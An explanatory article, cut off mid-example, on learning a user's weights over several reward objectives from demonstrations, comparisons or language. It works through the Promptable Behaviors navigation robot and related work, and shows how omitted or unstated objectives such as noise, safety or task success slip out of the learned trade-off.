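# Learning a user's reward trade-offs from preference feedback, and how competing or unstated objectives get ignored

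## Rewards with several objectives and a user's weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, the reward. Engineers usually write the reward as a single number, but users tend to care about several things at once and weigh them differently. For example, one user may want a household robot to be quick, while another wants it to be careful. Multi-objective methods keep these concerns as separate scores, and a growing body of work tries to learn from a person's choices how much each score should count for that person. This work covers robots, language models (the systems behind chatbots) and recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. Its characteristic weakness is that a system can only trade off concerns that its scores cover and the person's choices have revealed, and people care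 about many things they never express.

### Scores, weights and the Pareto front

A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose what to do or say. A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour, such as a robot's route through a house. An objective is one aspect of behaviour that the designers score separately, and a trajectory's reward vector is the list of its scores, one per objective.

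A robot has to find a lost object in a house. Its designers score it on speed, exploration (how thoroughly it searches) and safety (how well it avoids bumping into things). One user wants quiet because their child has just fallen asleep, and another is in a hurry. Both users come from *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023), which describes a navigation robot built for such cases. The two routes below are invented for illustration.

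| | Speed | Exploration | Safety | Value to the quiet user | Value to the hurried user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| Route B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.3 |

The last two columns depend on each user's weight vector, a list of numbers that sets how much each objective counts. By convention, the weights are never negative and sum to one. The quiet user has w = (0, 0.3, 0.7) and the hurried user has w = (1, 0, 0). The weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation, is the total after each score is multiplied by its weight. Route A's weighted sum for the quiet user is 0 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.23.

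Without weights, nobody can rank the two routes. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and here neither route dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. Routes A and B are both on it, but a route scoring (0.3, 0.5, 0.8) is not, because B is equally fast and scores higher on the other two objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same definition to policies, comparing their expected total reward on each objective.

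A weighted sum cannot reach every point on the front. For example, if we add a compromise route C with scores (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), no other route dominates it, yet no weight vector makes it the best choice. The halfway point between A and B is (0.6, 0.45, 0.55), which beats C on all three scores, so for any weights at least one of A and B beats C too. A robot that tossed a coin between A and B would get the halfway scores on average, and Hayes and colleagues note that such random mixtures can stand in for the points a weighted sum misses. But a parent would still get the noisy route on half the nights, and if they would rather have C every night, no weight vector can express that preference.

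There may be little reason to keep a vector of rewards for one user with known, unchanging weights, because the weighted sum is then a single reward like any other. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) identifies situations in which merging the objectives beforehand is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. In the most common one, nobody knows the user's weights at training time.

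Hayes and colleagues add that engineers who merge the objectives by hand end up guessing at other people's trade-offs and at how their own numbers will affect behaviour. The two-route example shows how poor such guesses can be. If we start from the quiet user's weights and gradually shift weight onto speed, shrinking the other two in proportion, the robot keeps choosing route B until speed holds about 0.49 of the total, then switches abruptly to A. Hayes and colleagues also report a case in which engineers had to make a clutch engage both quickly and smoothly. A first study used one hand-built reward and got acceptable results, but a later one tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies.

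Separate scores also make a decision easier to question. Suppose a robot smashes a vase. If it has a single reward, its owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the reward by 3.451 points. With separate scores, the owner can see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and can dispute the estimate or the trade-off.

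### From weights to choices

People rarely know their own weights as numbers. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, therefore treat each user as a hidden weight vector and ask only for comparisons: this option or that one? To work back from answers to weights, one needs an assumption about how weights produce answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. For a weighted reward it reads

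P(A over B) = σ(w·(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the reward vectors, the dot stands for the weighted sum, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The logistic function turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero, about 0.88 at 2 and about 0.12 at −2, so a larger gap in value means a more predictable choice.

For the quiet user, the gap between B and A is 0.81 − 0.23 = 0.58. Since σ(0.58) is about 0.64, this user picks B about 64% of the time. The hurried user's gap is 0.6 in favour of A, so this user picks A about 65% of the time.

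These probabilities look low for someone who values B at more than three times A because the formula uses the difference between the two values, not their ratio. With scores between 0 and 1 and weights that sum to one, the difference can't exceed 1, so the probability of picking the preferred option can't exceed σ(1), about 0.73. In practice, scores often add up over hundreds of steps, or researchers multiply the difference by a constant that represents how consistent the person is. With a constant of 10, the quiet user picks B 99.7% of the time. Shao and colleagues similarly note that scaling all the weights up or down changes only how reliably the user can tell two options apart, not which policy is best.

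The formula assumes that the person's preferences are a weighted sum and that they stay constant over time, which Hwang and colleagues explicitly say their own method assumes. It also attributes every choice of a lower-valued option to chance.

### Disagreement between users, conflict within one

Suppose a company trains a single reward on the choices of many customers, half of them quiet users and half hurried. The quiet users pick A over B 36% of the time and the hurried users 65%, so in the pooled data A is chosen almost exactly half the time. The single reward that best fits these data values the two routes almost equally, with a gap of about 0.01. More data of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty about that gap. The Bradley–Terry model would fit the same reward if every customer found the routes almost equally good, even though here the quiet users tend to prefer B and the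 hurried users A.

Language models have the same problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) describe one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one; a shared reward averages the two preferences and satisfies neither user. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most methods that learn from human comparisons still assume one underlying reward and treat disagreement between people as noise. Lee and colleagues build on an approach that uses a common set of scoring functions, called base reward functions, and gives each user a personal vector of weights over them. A system can learn both the functions and the weights from the pooled choices of many users if it records which user made each choice.

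Personal weights are less useful for a user who is torn, such as a parent with a sleeping child and a taxi at the door. Averaging the two users' weights gives (0.5, 0.15, 0.35), which values route A at 0.565 and route B at 0.555, so the formula predicts that the parent is about equally likely to choose either. That prediction is right for someone who doesn't mind which route the robot takes. But that person would switch to whichever route became slightly quicker, while the torn parent might well still be unable to choose.

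Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, use the term incomparability for cases where a user is torn between two options, and want systems to record it. Their users may give four answers: the first option, the second, no difference, or cannot compare. They cite behavioural experiments as evidence against the common practice of discarding pairs that a person declines to rank, which assumes that the person has failed at the task. In one of these experiments, people who could postpone a choice chose more consistently than people who had to make one.

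In their extension of the Bradley–Terry model, "cannot compare" becomes more likely as the differences between two options spread out across the objectives. The differences between A and B are widely spread, at 0.6, −0.3 and −0.7. The researchers prove that under this model, with three or more objectives, even unlimited answers of all four kinds would determine only the sum of the person's scores for each option, so infinitely many sets of individual objectives would fit the same answers.

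### Omitted, underspecified and unstated

Taken literally, the hurried user's weights put zero on safety, so a route scoring (0.91, 0, 0) beats one scoring (0.90, 1, 1), and the robot should drive through the living room to save a moment, even if it hits the furniture. Someone in a hurry presumably still doesn't want that. This preference could be missing from the weights for more than one reason, and the fix depends on the reason.

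Safety may be an underspecified objective, meaning that the reward includes it but the user's feedback is not enough to determine its weight. Suppose the hurried user chose A over B. Weights of (1, 0, 0) would explain the choice, but so would (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), under which A is worth 0.63 and B 0.51. If the two options in every pair had the same safety score, those scores would cancel out of the formula and the user's choices would give no information about the safety weight. Better-chosen comparisons can fix this, such as one between two routes that differ only in how many chairs they hit.

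Demonstrations reveal how much a user cares about an objective only if the user is paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot then cannot tell whether the laptop was unimportant or the person had too much else to think about. The paper's model multiplies each objective's weight by the amount of attention the person gave that objective. When attention is zero, the product is zero whatever the weight, and the demonstrations look the same as those of someone who does not care about the objective. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), also by Merker, Walker and Bobu, adds this attention factor to the Bradley–Terry formula, so a choice between two options can hide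 a weight in the same way.

An omitted objective is something the user cares about that the reward does not contain. If the designers had scored only speed and exploration, route A would be (0.9, 0.3) and route B (0.3, 0.6), and no weighting of those scores could represent a collision. Comparisons might even mislead the system, because the quiet user would still choose B and the system would conclude that this user values exploration highly. Someone has to add the missing score before the system can give it a weight.

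*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a reward that refers to only J of them, where J < L. In its recommender-system example, the designers include advertising revenue and engagement quality in the reward but leave out the diversity of what people see and the well-being of the community, which is extremely hard to measure.

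An unstated preference is one the user holds but has not expressed, in words or in the feedback collected. The term describes what the user has communicated, and it is independent of the other two. A user who tells a robot "Find my keys, I'm late" leaves the preference for undamaged furniture unstated, whether or not the robot has a safety score. If it has one, a sensible default weight on safety would serve that preference without anyone mentioning it. Conversely, if a user tells the robot to be careful around the dog but nothing in the reward scores the dog's safety, that safety remains an omitted objective.

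*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) offers a reason why people leave so many preferences unstated. In its example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. The vase is already intact, as vases in people's homes generally are, and people don't think of wishes that are already satisfied when they give instructions. There are also far more things a robot should not do than things it should.

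### How two fields came together

These ideas come from two lines of research that were largely separate for years. Multi-objective reinforcement learning represented rewards as vectors, but it generally relied on engineers to write a score for every objective. Preference-based reinforcement learning learned from comparisons instead, but it mostly assumed that each person judged options by a single overall score. It took shape around 2011 and 2012, according to Drago and colleagues, and drew new attention with the rise of large language models.

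Researchers have since combined the two in different ways. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) give a person a weight vector with each pair of trajectories and ask which trajectory is better under those weights. The same pair can then get opposite answers, as A and B do above, and a system can learn a score for every objective from enough of these answers. Drago and colleagues object that this is demanding, because people must put numbers on their own judgements and then combine them in proportions someone else chose. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) drop the stated weights and learn objectives and policies together from several teachers whose preferences conflict, though their main tests used scripted teachers and only a small experiment involved real people.

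Shao and colleagues instead assume that the objectives are known and only the user's weights are hidden. This makes the problem far smaller, because they only have to learn a handful of numbers per person. Hwang and colleagues also separate the objectives from the weights. They first train one policy that accepts any weight vector as an input, then work out which weights a particular user wants.

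## A navigation robot that accepts any weighting

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang and colleagues serve both the quiet and the hurried user with a single weight-conditioned policy, which takes the weight vector as an input alongside camera images. They freeze the policy after training, so adapting the robot to a new user means finding at most five numbers.

Training a separate policy for every weighting would take many policies, because the number of weightings grows very quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, three objectives allow 66 weight vectors and five allow 1,001. Hwang and colleagues took the idea of varying the reward during training from Ask4Help, an earlier system in which a policy decided when to call in an expert. Ask4Help adjusted a single preference, while *Promptable Behaviors* handles up to five objectives and adds three ways of working out the weights from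 what a user does, chooses or says.

### Training on random weights

The robot exists only in simulation, mostly in a collection of computer-generated houses called ProcTHOR. It receives a camera image and the name of an object to find. At each step it can move ahead, turn left or right, look up or down, or declare that it is done. It succeeds if it declares this within 500 steps, with the object in view and within one metre. Hwang and colleagues trained the policy for 130 million steps in 10,000 houses and tested it on 100 searches in 67 houses not used in training. They also trained a "flee" version, which has only three objectives and must get as far as possible from its starting point.

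Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for Promptable Behaviors*, give the scoring rule for each objective in the search task:

| Objective | Score at each step |
|---|---|
| Time efficiency | −0.01, whatever the robot does |
| Path efficiency | Depends on the distance to the target before and after the step |
| House exploration | 0.1 for reaching a new place, until the target comes into view |
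| Object exploration | 4 times the fraction of the house's objects that the robot sees for the first time |
| Safety | −0.005 for each nearby point the robot cannot reach, once there are enough of them and while the target is out of view |

At the start of each training run, the program draws a weight vector uniformly at random from the valid ones and keeps it for the whole run. The reward at each step is the weighted sum of the five scores, plus a fixed bonus for finding the object. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises that reward. Because the policy takes the weights as input, it can learn to walk past a spare bedroom on one run and search it on another.

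The five weights could easily have little effect alongside the thousands of numbers that describe an image, so a small network first expands them to 30 numbers. These select from and blend 30 learned vectors, known as a codebook. The blended vector is combined with the image features and fed into a network with a memory of earlier steps. The codebook's benefit seems modest. After 50 million training steps, the average success rate over 11 different weightings was 0.396 with the codebook and 0.393 with the raw weights, although the codebook's results varied less. A lookup table of whole-number weights did slightly better, at 0.409, but the researchers rejected it because (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (8, 2, 2, 2, 2) express the same preference, and that ambiguity would make it harder to infer a person's weights from their behaviour.

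To test whether the finished policy responds to its weights, Hwang and colleagues favoured one objective at a time, giving it a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.125. The last three columns of the table below are scores on a common scale, where higher is better.

| Favoured objective | Success rate | Average steps | Time efficiency | House exploration | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.600 | 86 | 0.824 | 0.336 | 0.770 |
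| Time efficiency | 0.560 | 52 | 0.927 | 0.078 | 0.772 |
| Path efficiency | 0.650 | 115 | 0.737 | 0.451 | 0.665 |
| House exploration | 0.680 | 159 | 0.605 | 0.995 | 0.563 |
| Object exploration | 0.650 | 95 | 0.798 | 0.358 | 0.754 |
| Safety | 0.500 | 52 | 0.927 | 0.083 | 0.829 |

The trade-off between speed and exploration works as intended. A robot that favours exploration takes three times as many steps as one that favours speed and covers far more of the house. The effect of favouring safety is less clear. It raises the safety score only from 0.770 to 0.829, and the resulting robot is exactly as fast as one that favours speed. This may be because the safety penalty accumulates with every step in a cramped place, so taking fewer steps also tends to improve the safety score.

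The same overlap is clearer in RoboTHOR, a second set of simulated rooms, where Hwang and colleagues gave the favoured objective ten times the weight of the others. The safety penalty per run averaged 3.16 points with equal weights and 1.485 with safety favoured, but it was almost as low with path efficiency favoured (1.488) or time efficiency favoured (1.500). The difference was still visible in some individual runs. In one, the speed-favouring robot hit an obstacle in the middle of a room and the safety-favouring one did not. In another, the safety-favouring robot took a longer but wider route.

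Hwang and colleagues also trained separate policies, each with its own fixed weighting. The one that favoured house exploration explored much more than the single policy ever did, but it found the object in only 20% of runs, after an average of 351 steps. The single policy therefore did not obviously perform worse for being flexible, and it needed much less computation. The exact margins may be unreliable, because the published results for the object-exploration specialist match those for an ordinary single-reward robot to three decimals on success, safety and both kinds of exploration. This may be a copying error.

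### Three ways to find a user's weights

Once the policy is frozen, the unknown is the weight vector w, and each channel has its own way of scoring a candidate.

In the first, the user steers the simulated robot through one search. The program then looks for the weights under which the frozen policy would most probably have taken the same actions. It minimises

L(w) = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ; w)

where aₜ is the user's action at step t, sₜ is what the robot has seen up to then, and π is the probability that the policy gives to that action under weights w. Say the user turns into a spare bedroom. If the policy would do that with probability 0.6 under exploration-heavy weights and 0.1 under speed-heavy ones, the step adds 0.51 to the loss of the first candidate and 2.30 to that of the second. The program adjusts the weights by gradient descent from several starting points and averages the results.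 In a demonstration that Hwang and colleagues presented with the paper, the user had just moved in and wanted to see the layout of the house. The program inferred a weight of 0.463 on house exploration and 0.210 on path efficiency, with the rest spread over the other three.

The second channel uses comparisons. In the simple version, the user sees two trajectories and picks the better one, or skips the pair if it is too hard to tell them apart. The program then computes the weights that make all the user's answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

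Hwang and colleagues also introduced group comparison, in which the user chooses between two sets of trajectories, each from its own region of possible weights. In one example, every trajectory in the first set had a safety weight of at least 0.5, and every trajectory in the second had a house-exploration weight of at least 0.5. A single trajectory might look careful by chance, but several make the difference easier to see. If the user prefers the first set, the program discards the second set's region. Each answer adds a constraint of the form a·w < b, where w is the weights and a and b describe the boundary of the discarded region. After the last answer, the program picks the most probable weights among those that satisfy every constraint.

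This can narrow the search quickly, but a mistaken answer can permanently remove the user's true weights, whereas in the simple version later answers can outweigh the mistake. The supplement therefore includes a theorem on how large the groups must be. It assumes that the true weights lie in one of the two regions and that any single pair of trajectories misleads the user up to a third of the time. If a group must win more than two thirds of the pairs, five pairs are enough to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5%. The proof uses specially constructed pairs, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments sampled trajectories somewhat differently.

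The third channel is a sentence from the user. The program sends it to ChatGPT with a description of the task and the objectives, and a request for five weights that sum to one. Some versions of the prompt also include six worked examples written by experts, or an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

The worked examples show the model how to weight objectives the user does not mention. For a user whose child is asleep, the example answer gives safety 0.6 and divides the remaining 0.4 equally among the four unmentioned objectives. That is a reasonable default, but it treats silence about speed the same as silence about exploration. The examples for the flee task are less consistent. A user who asks for "safety first, then exploration" gets a weight of 0.0 on time because the instruction does not mention it, while other users' unmentioned objectives get 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. The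 prompt also includes the instruction that the weights "should be spiked", so a user with balanced concerns would probably get a robot with lopsided weights.

### How close the inferred weights came

Hwang and colleagues collected demonstrations and feedback for five scenarios, including the quiet and urgent ones. Experts had specified suitable weights for each. The table compares the inferred weights with the experts' by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors have the same proportions and 0 when no objective has weight in both.

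| Channel | Answers from the user | Trajectories watched | Similarity to expert weights | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| Single pairs | 20 | 40 | 0.356 | – |
| Single pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Single pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | – |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| ChatGPT, step by step | 1 instruction | 0 | 0.614 | 0.600 |

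Groups help even when the user's viewing time is held fixed. With 100 trajectories to watch, single pairs reached 0.358 and groups of two reached 0.935. Single pairs needed ten times as many trajectories to come close to that score. Groups of five did a little worse than groups of two with 100 trajectories, presumably because the user could give only ten answers.

Single pairs scored poorly, and the weights inferred from them put everything on one objective. Hwang and colleagues measured how concentrated the inferred weights were, and single pairs gave 0.800, the maximum for five weights, at every sample size. With few comparisons, the weights that best fit the answers tend to be extreme. If the expert weights look like (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), putting everything on the right objective scores 0.949 and putting everything on a wrong one scores 0.158. An average of 0.356 would then mean that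 the program picked the right objective about a quarter of the time, compared with a fifth by chance. At 500 comparisons, the same calculation gives about 93%.

By the same arithmetic, equal weights, which reflect no knowledge of the user, have a similarity of 0.707 to that expert vector. That matches the score from a single demonstration and is higher than any of the language results. The published tables don't include this baseline. It would be lower if the experts' weights were more concentrated, falling to about 0.55 against a vector with 0.8 on one objective and 0.05 on each of the others. Still, a similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 is weak evidence that the program has learned anything about a particular person.

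Among the language results, asking ChatGPT to reason step by step gave the best score. A plain request scored 0.530, adding the worked examples scored 0.529, and combining the examples with step-by-step reasoning scored 0.482. Llama-2-70B, an open model of the same period, scored no higher than 0.360. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would do with the same prompt.

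For the human win rates in the last column, five people read a description of a user's situation and saw two trajectories, one from the weights inferred for that situation and the other from the weights inferred for another of the five situations. The win rate is how often they chose the trajectory meant for the situation they had read about, so guessing would give 0.5. Each person judged 50 pairs per channel, for a total of 250 judgements per channel and a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. Groups of two, at 0.650, are clearly better than guessing, but a single demonstration and 50 single pairs might not be.

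People matched even the best channel's behaviour to the right situation only about two times in three. Some of the shortfall may come from the policy rather than the weights, because two weightings can lead to nearly the same route. A test with the experts' own weights would have shown how much, but Hwang and colleagues do not report one. The two measures also rank the channels differently. ChatGPT's weights were further from the experts' than those from a demonstration or from groups of five, but people matched its trajectories to the right situation more often. The raters were also judging on behalf of an imagined user, and nobody in the test lived with a robot that had learned their own preferences.

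### Success and silence

None of the five weights represents how much the user cares about finding the object. Hwang and colleagues left success out of the preferences because they regarded it as a default expectation, and most users would surely agree. But the success rate varied with the weights: it was 0.600 with equal weights, 0.500 with safety favoured and 0.680 with house exploration favoured. With 100 test runs for each weighting, a ten-point difference could be chance, but the eighteen-point difference between safety and exploration is less likely to be.

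The training reward did include success. According to the supplement, the robot received an unweighted bonus of 10 when it first identified the target, added to the weighted sum of the other rewards. The preprint does not mention this bonus. Without some such bonus, under weights of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), each step would reduce the reward by 0.01 and nothing would increase it, so the best policy would be to declare the search over immediately.

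The bonus is substantial compared with the penalties it competes against. In the RoboTHOR runs, the time penalty added up to between 1.6 and 2.0 points per run before weighting, and the safety penalty to between 1.5 and 3.2. A perfect policy would therefore rarely abandon an object it could find. Trained policies are imperfect, and the step counts suggest what went wrong. The safety-favouring robot ended its runs after 52 steps on average and the exploration-favouring one after 159. A weighting that favours visiting new places gives the robot frequent rewards for continuing to search, while one that mostly penalises steps gives it reasons to stop and only a distant bonus for carrying on. Hwang and colleagues do not discuss the cause, and the effect was smaller elsewhere. Success ranged from 0.700 to 0.737 in the ProcTHOR flee task, compared with 0.41 to 0.48 in RoboTHOR.

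If the parent with a sleeping child asks the robot to take care, it may therefore also search less persistently. The parent can't ask for "quiet, but do find it", because the bonus is the same for everyone and none of the three channels can change it.

Noise is also missing. The quiet scenario relies on the safety weight, but the safety score counts points the robot cannot reach within a square about three metres wide. It does not measure sound or directly count collisions. The score is a fair stand-in because keeping clear of furniture will usually prevent bangs, but a robot with a loud motor would still get the maximum safety score for driving through an open nursery. In the terms of the previous section, noise is an omitted objective, and the parent's comparisons could only raise the weight on a substitute for it.

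### What later robots changed

Hwang and colleagues assumed that a user's preferences are fixed and linear, and left dynamic and non-linear preferences to future work. Several robotics groups have since let the weights change while the robot runs.

In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) criticise *Promptable Behaviors* for ignoring context. For example, someone might want a robot to keep its distance in a crowded shop but not mind how close it comes in an empty corridor. Their system stores each request as a written rule with the conditions under which it applies, such as the type of room or the presence of people. One AI model describes the scene from the camera image, another updates the rules, and a third turns the relevant rules into weights for an already trained policy. Users can read and correct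 the rules. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions are fixed requirements, and the system is supposed to reject any request that conflicts with them.

Tests on a real robot covered an office, a kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs per condition. Asking the robot to stay away from people increased its average distance from them in all three places, for example from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in the kitchen. But asking for efficiency in the kitchen shortened the route from 3.26 to 2.96 metres while cutting the average speed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, so the trip would have taken more than twice as long. The weights can also arrive late, because describing a new scene and translating the rules took about 13 seconds in total. At its normal speed, the robot would cover three metres in that time, which is almost the whole kitchen route.

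In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot adjusts its own objective weights. A second network, trained while the weight-conditioned policy stays frozen, chooses the weights from the robot's current state. To prevent erratic switching, this network updates the weights less often than the policy acts and is penalized for abrupt changes. The penalty shrinks when the robot's commands or posture change quickly, so that the robot can still react. The weights therefore serve more as a control setting than as a record of what somebody wants.

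Keeping the task outside the weights has remained common, with mixed results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, trained a humanoid robot to get up after a fall. The task reward was fixed, and the weights only set the priority between saving energy and resisting pushes. In simulated trials with strong pushes, the robot stayed standing 62% of the time with all the weight on energy and 97% of the time with all the weight on resistance, which used about 44% more energy. This is arguably a fair trade, since resisting pushes was one of the two objectives, but an owner who asks a robot to save energy may not expect it to fall so much more often. Such a loss is not inevitable. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) reports a walking humanoid that never fell at any of the weightings tested, which balanced following commands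 against yielding to outside forces.

The way training combines the objectives also seems to matter. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much changing one weight disturbs the other objectives, as happened with safety and speed in the navigation robot. Their simulated humanoids had a fixed task reward and five weighted style rewards, for qualities such as arm swing and smoothness. One version of the training added up the weighted rewards before learning, as *Promptable Behaviors* does. Another estimated separately for each objective how much better an action had turned out than expected, then combined the estimates.

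In the first of Huang and colleagues' two simulators, adding up the rewards early made each style respond about twice as strongly to its own weight, and the robot scored 0.76 on its task, compared with 0.41 without the early sum. But changing one weight also disturbed the other styles more than twice as much. In the second simulator, the early sum again caused more disturbance, though by a smaller margin, and the task scores were almost equal. Huang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every measure. Their results suggest that some of the overlap in the navigation robot could come from the training method as well as from how its designers scored safety.

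All of these systems still use a weighted sum at any given moment. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) replaces it with a priority order that depends on the context. The robot does as well as it can on the first objective and uses the second only to choose among the options that remain. If safety comes first, no gain in speed can make up for a loss of safety. This suits users who refuse to trade safety for speed, but it suits others badly because the smallest gain in safety would justify any delay. The method also needs someone to supply the contexts and orderings, or expert data from which to infer them.

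Some recent work describes preferences to the robot in words instead of numerical weights. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 312 tasks for robot arms controlled by models that take in images and language. A robot might have to put a mug on a table with the handle facing outward, or use a coaster because the user likes to protect surfaces. The benchmark scores task completion and preference satisfaction separately, so satisfying a preference cannot hide a failed task. Current models struggled to follow such preferences without extra training. Training on examples helped, but combining two preferences or handling a conflict between them remained difficult. The benchmark includes only preferences that someone has put into words and a program can check, so it does not test whether a robot can infer a preference from past interactions with a person.

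## Recovering a user's weights from comparisons

When the designers have already chosen the objectives and a program can score any route on them, only the user's weights are unknown. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the user's answers most probable. With few comparisons, this method tends to put all the weight on one objective, as it did for the navigation robot when users compared single pairs.

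### Why few answers give extreme weights

Suppose a user picks route A over route B. Route A scores 0.6 higher on speed, 0.3 lower on exploration and 0.7 lower on safety, so the Bradley–Terry model gives this choice a probability of σ(0.6w₁ − 0.3w₂ − 0.7w₃). The likelihood of a weight vector (w₁, w₂, w₃) is the probability it gives to the user's choice.

| Weights (speed, exploration, safety) | Value of A minus value of B | Likelihood after a choice of A |
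|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.646 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.12 | 0.530 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | −0.13 | 0.467 |
| (0, 0.3, 0.7) | −0.58 | 0.359 |

No weight vector fits better than (1, 0, 0), and any single answer gives a similar result. Let d be the chosen option's score minus the rejected option's on each objective. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, w·d is a weighted average of the numbers in d, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only when all the weight is on the objective with that difference. Since σ is increasing, those weights also have the highest likelihood. The best fit is therefore a corner of the simplex of possible weight vectors, which is a triangle when there are three objectives, and every other objective gets zero weight. The only exception is a tie for the largest difference, where any split between the tied objectives fits equally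 well.

The estimate can be badly off even if the user answers exactly as expected. The quiet user, with weights of (0, 0.3, 0.7), will usually pick B. B's biggest advantage is on safety, so maximum likelihood returns (0, 0, 1), which omits the user's 0.3 weight on exploration.

A few more answers may not help. For small differences in value, log σ(x) is nearly a straight line, so the fit depends almost entirely on the sum of the difference lists. In effect, the program treats ten answers as one large answer and returns another corner. If the user is as noisy as the model assumes, many of the differences cancel out as answers accumulate, and the slight curve in log σ(x) then pulls the estimate towards the true weights.

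If the user is more consistent than the model assumes, the estimate may never reach the user's true weights. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) gives an example with two objectives and a user whose true weights are (0.1, 0.9). Almost all the questions are easy: one option is a point better on the first objective, and the two are equal on the second. Anyone who puts any weight on the first objective would pick the better option, so these answers don't show how large that weight is. In one harder question, the user accepts a loss of four points on the first objective to gain one on the second, which proves that the first weight is below 0.2. A program that assumes a noisy user still returns (1, 0), because a larger first weight makes each of the easy answers slightly more probable. By the formula in the paper's proof, 19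 easy questions for each hard one are enough to cause this error, and repeating the whole set doesn't change the estimate.

The mistake in this example comes from assuming noise that isn't there. With the right noise level and questions that are varied enough, maximum likelihood would eventually find the weights. But nobody knows a user's noise level in advance, and few users will answer hundreds of questions.

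### Averaging over plausible weights

A Bayesian program keeps a probability for every weight vector instead of a single best guess. It starts with a prior, the probabilities before any answers, and after each answer multiplies every vector's probability by its likelihood. A uniform prior treats all weight vectors as equally likely, so it leaves the peak where it was, at (1, 0, 0). The average over all the vectors is much less extreme, about (0.37, 0.33, 0.31) after one choice of A. If the user never makes mistakes, that answer rules out every vector that favours B, and the average becomes (0.62, 0.22, 0.15).

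A robot can reasonably act on the average weights. A route's value is a weighted sum, so its expected value across all plausible weights equals its value under the average weights. Unlike a robot that used either average, one that used (1, 0, 0) would give up all exploration and safety for the slightest gain in speed. A different prior can also move the peak. For example, a prior proportional to the product of the three weights is zero wherever any weight is zero, and under it the single best estimate after a choice of A is (0.38, 0.32, 0.30).

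However, the safety weight of 0.31 in these estimates comes from the prior the designers chose, not from anything the user did. A different prior would have given a different weight. A safe default is still better than a zero the user never asked for, but the system should not present it as something learned about the user.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping every set of weights that fits a person's answers. Under this approach, the choice of A would still allow any safety weight from 0 to 0.46. The paper tested this on 80 people who evaluate language models, using up to eight early comparisons from each. If an evaluator's answers contradicted one another, the program decided only when one option dominated the other. Across 4,847 later comparisons, the method settled just 110 more cases than dominance alone, a gain of 2.3 percentage points. A handful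 of answers evidently leaves most real conflicts between objectives unresolved, even though a single best-fitting vector would have decided nearly all of them.

### Measuring how much better one option is

Shao and colleagues' algorithm measures the value of several policies relative to one another and then solves for the weights, rather than fitting a curve to the answers. They assume the user states a preference whenever two policies differ in value by more than a small threshold ε and otherwise calls them indistinguishable, with no other noise.

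The method begins by finding the policy that does best on each objective and asking the user to compare these policies in turn. The winner becomes the benchmark. Suppose the quiet user is offered route A, which is the fastest, route B, which is the safest, and a new route D, which explores the most and scores (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). This user values A at 0.23, B at 0.81 and D at 0.55, so B wins after two comparisons.

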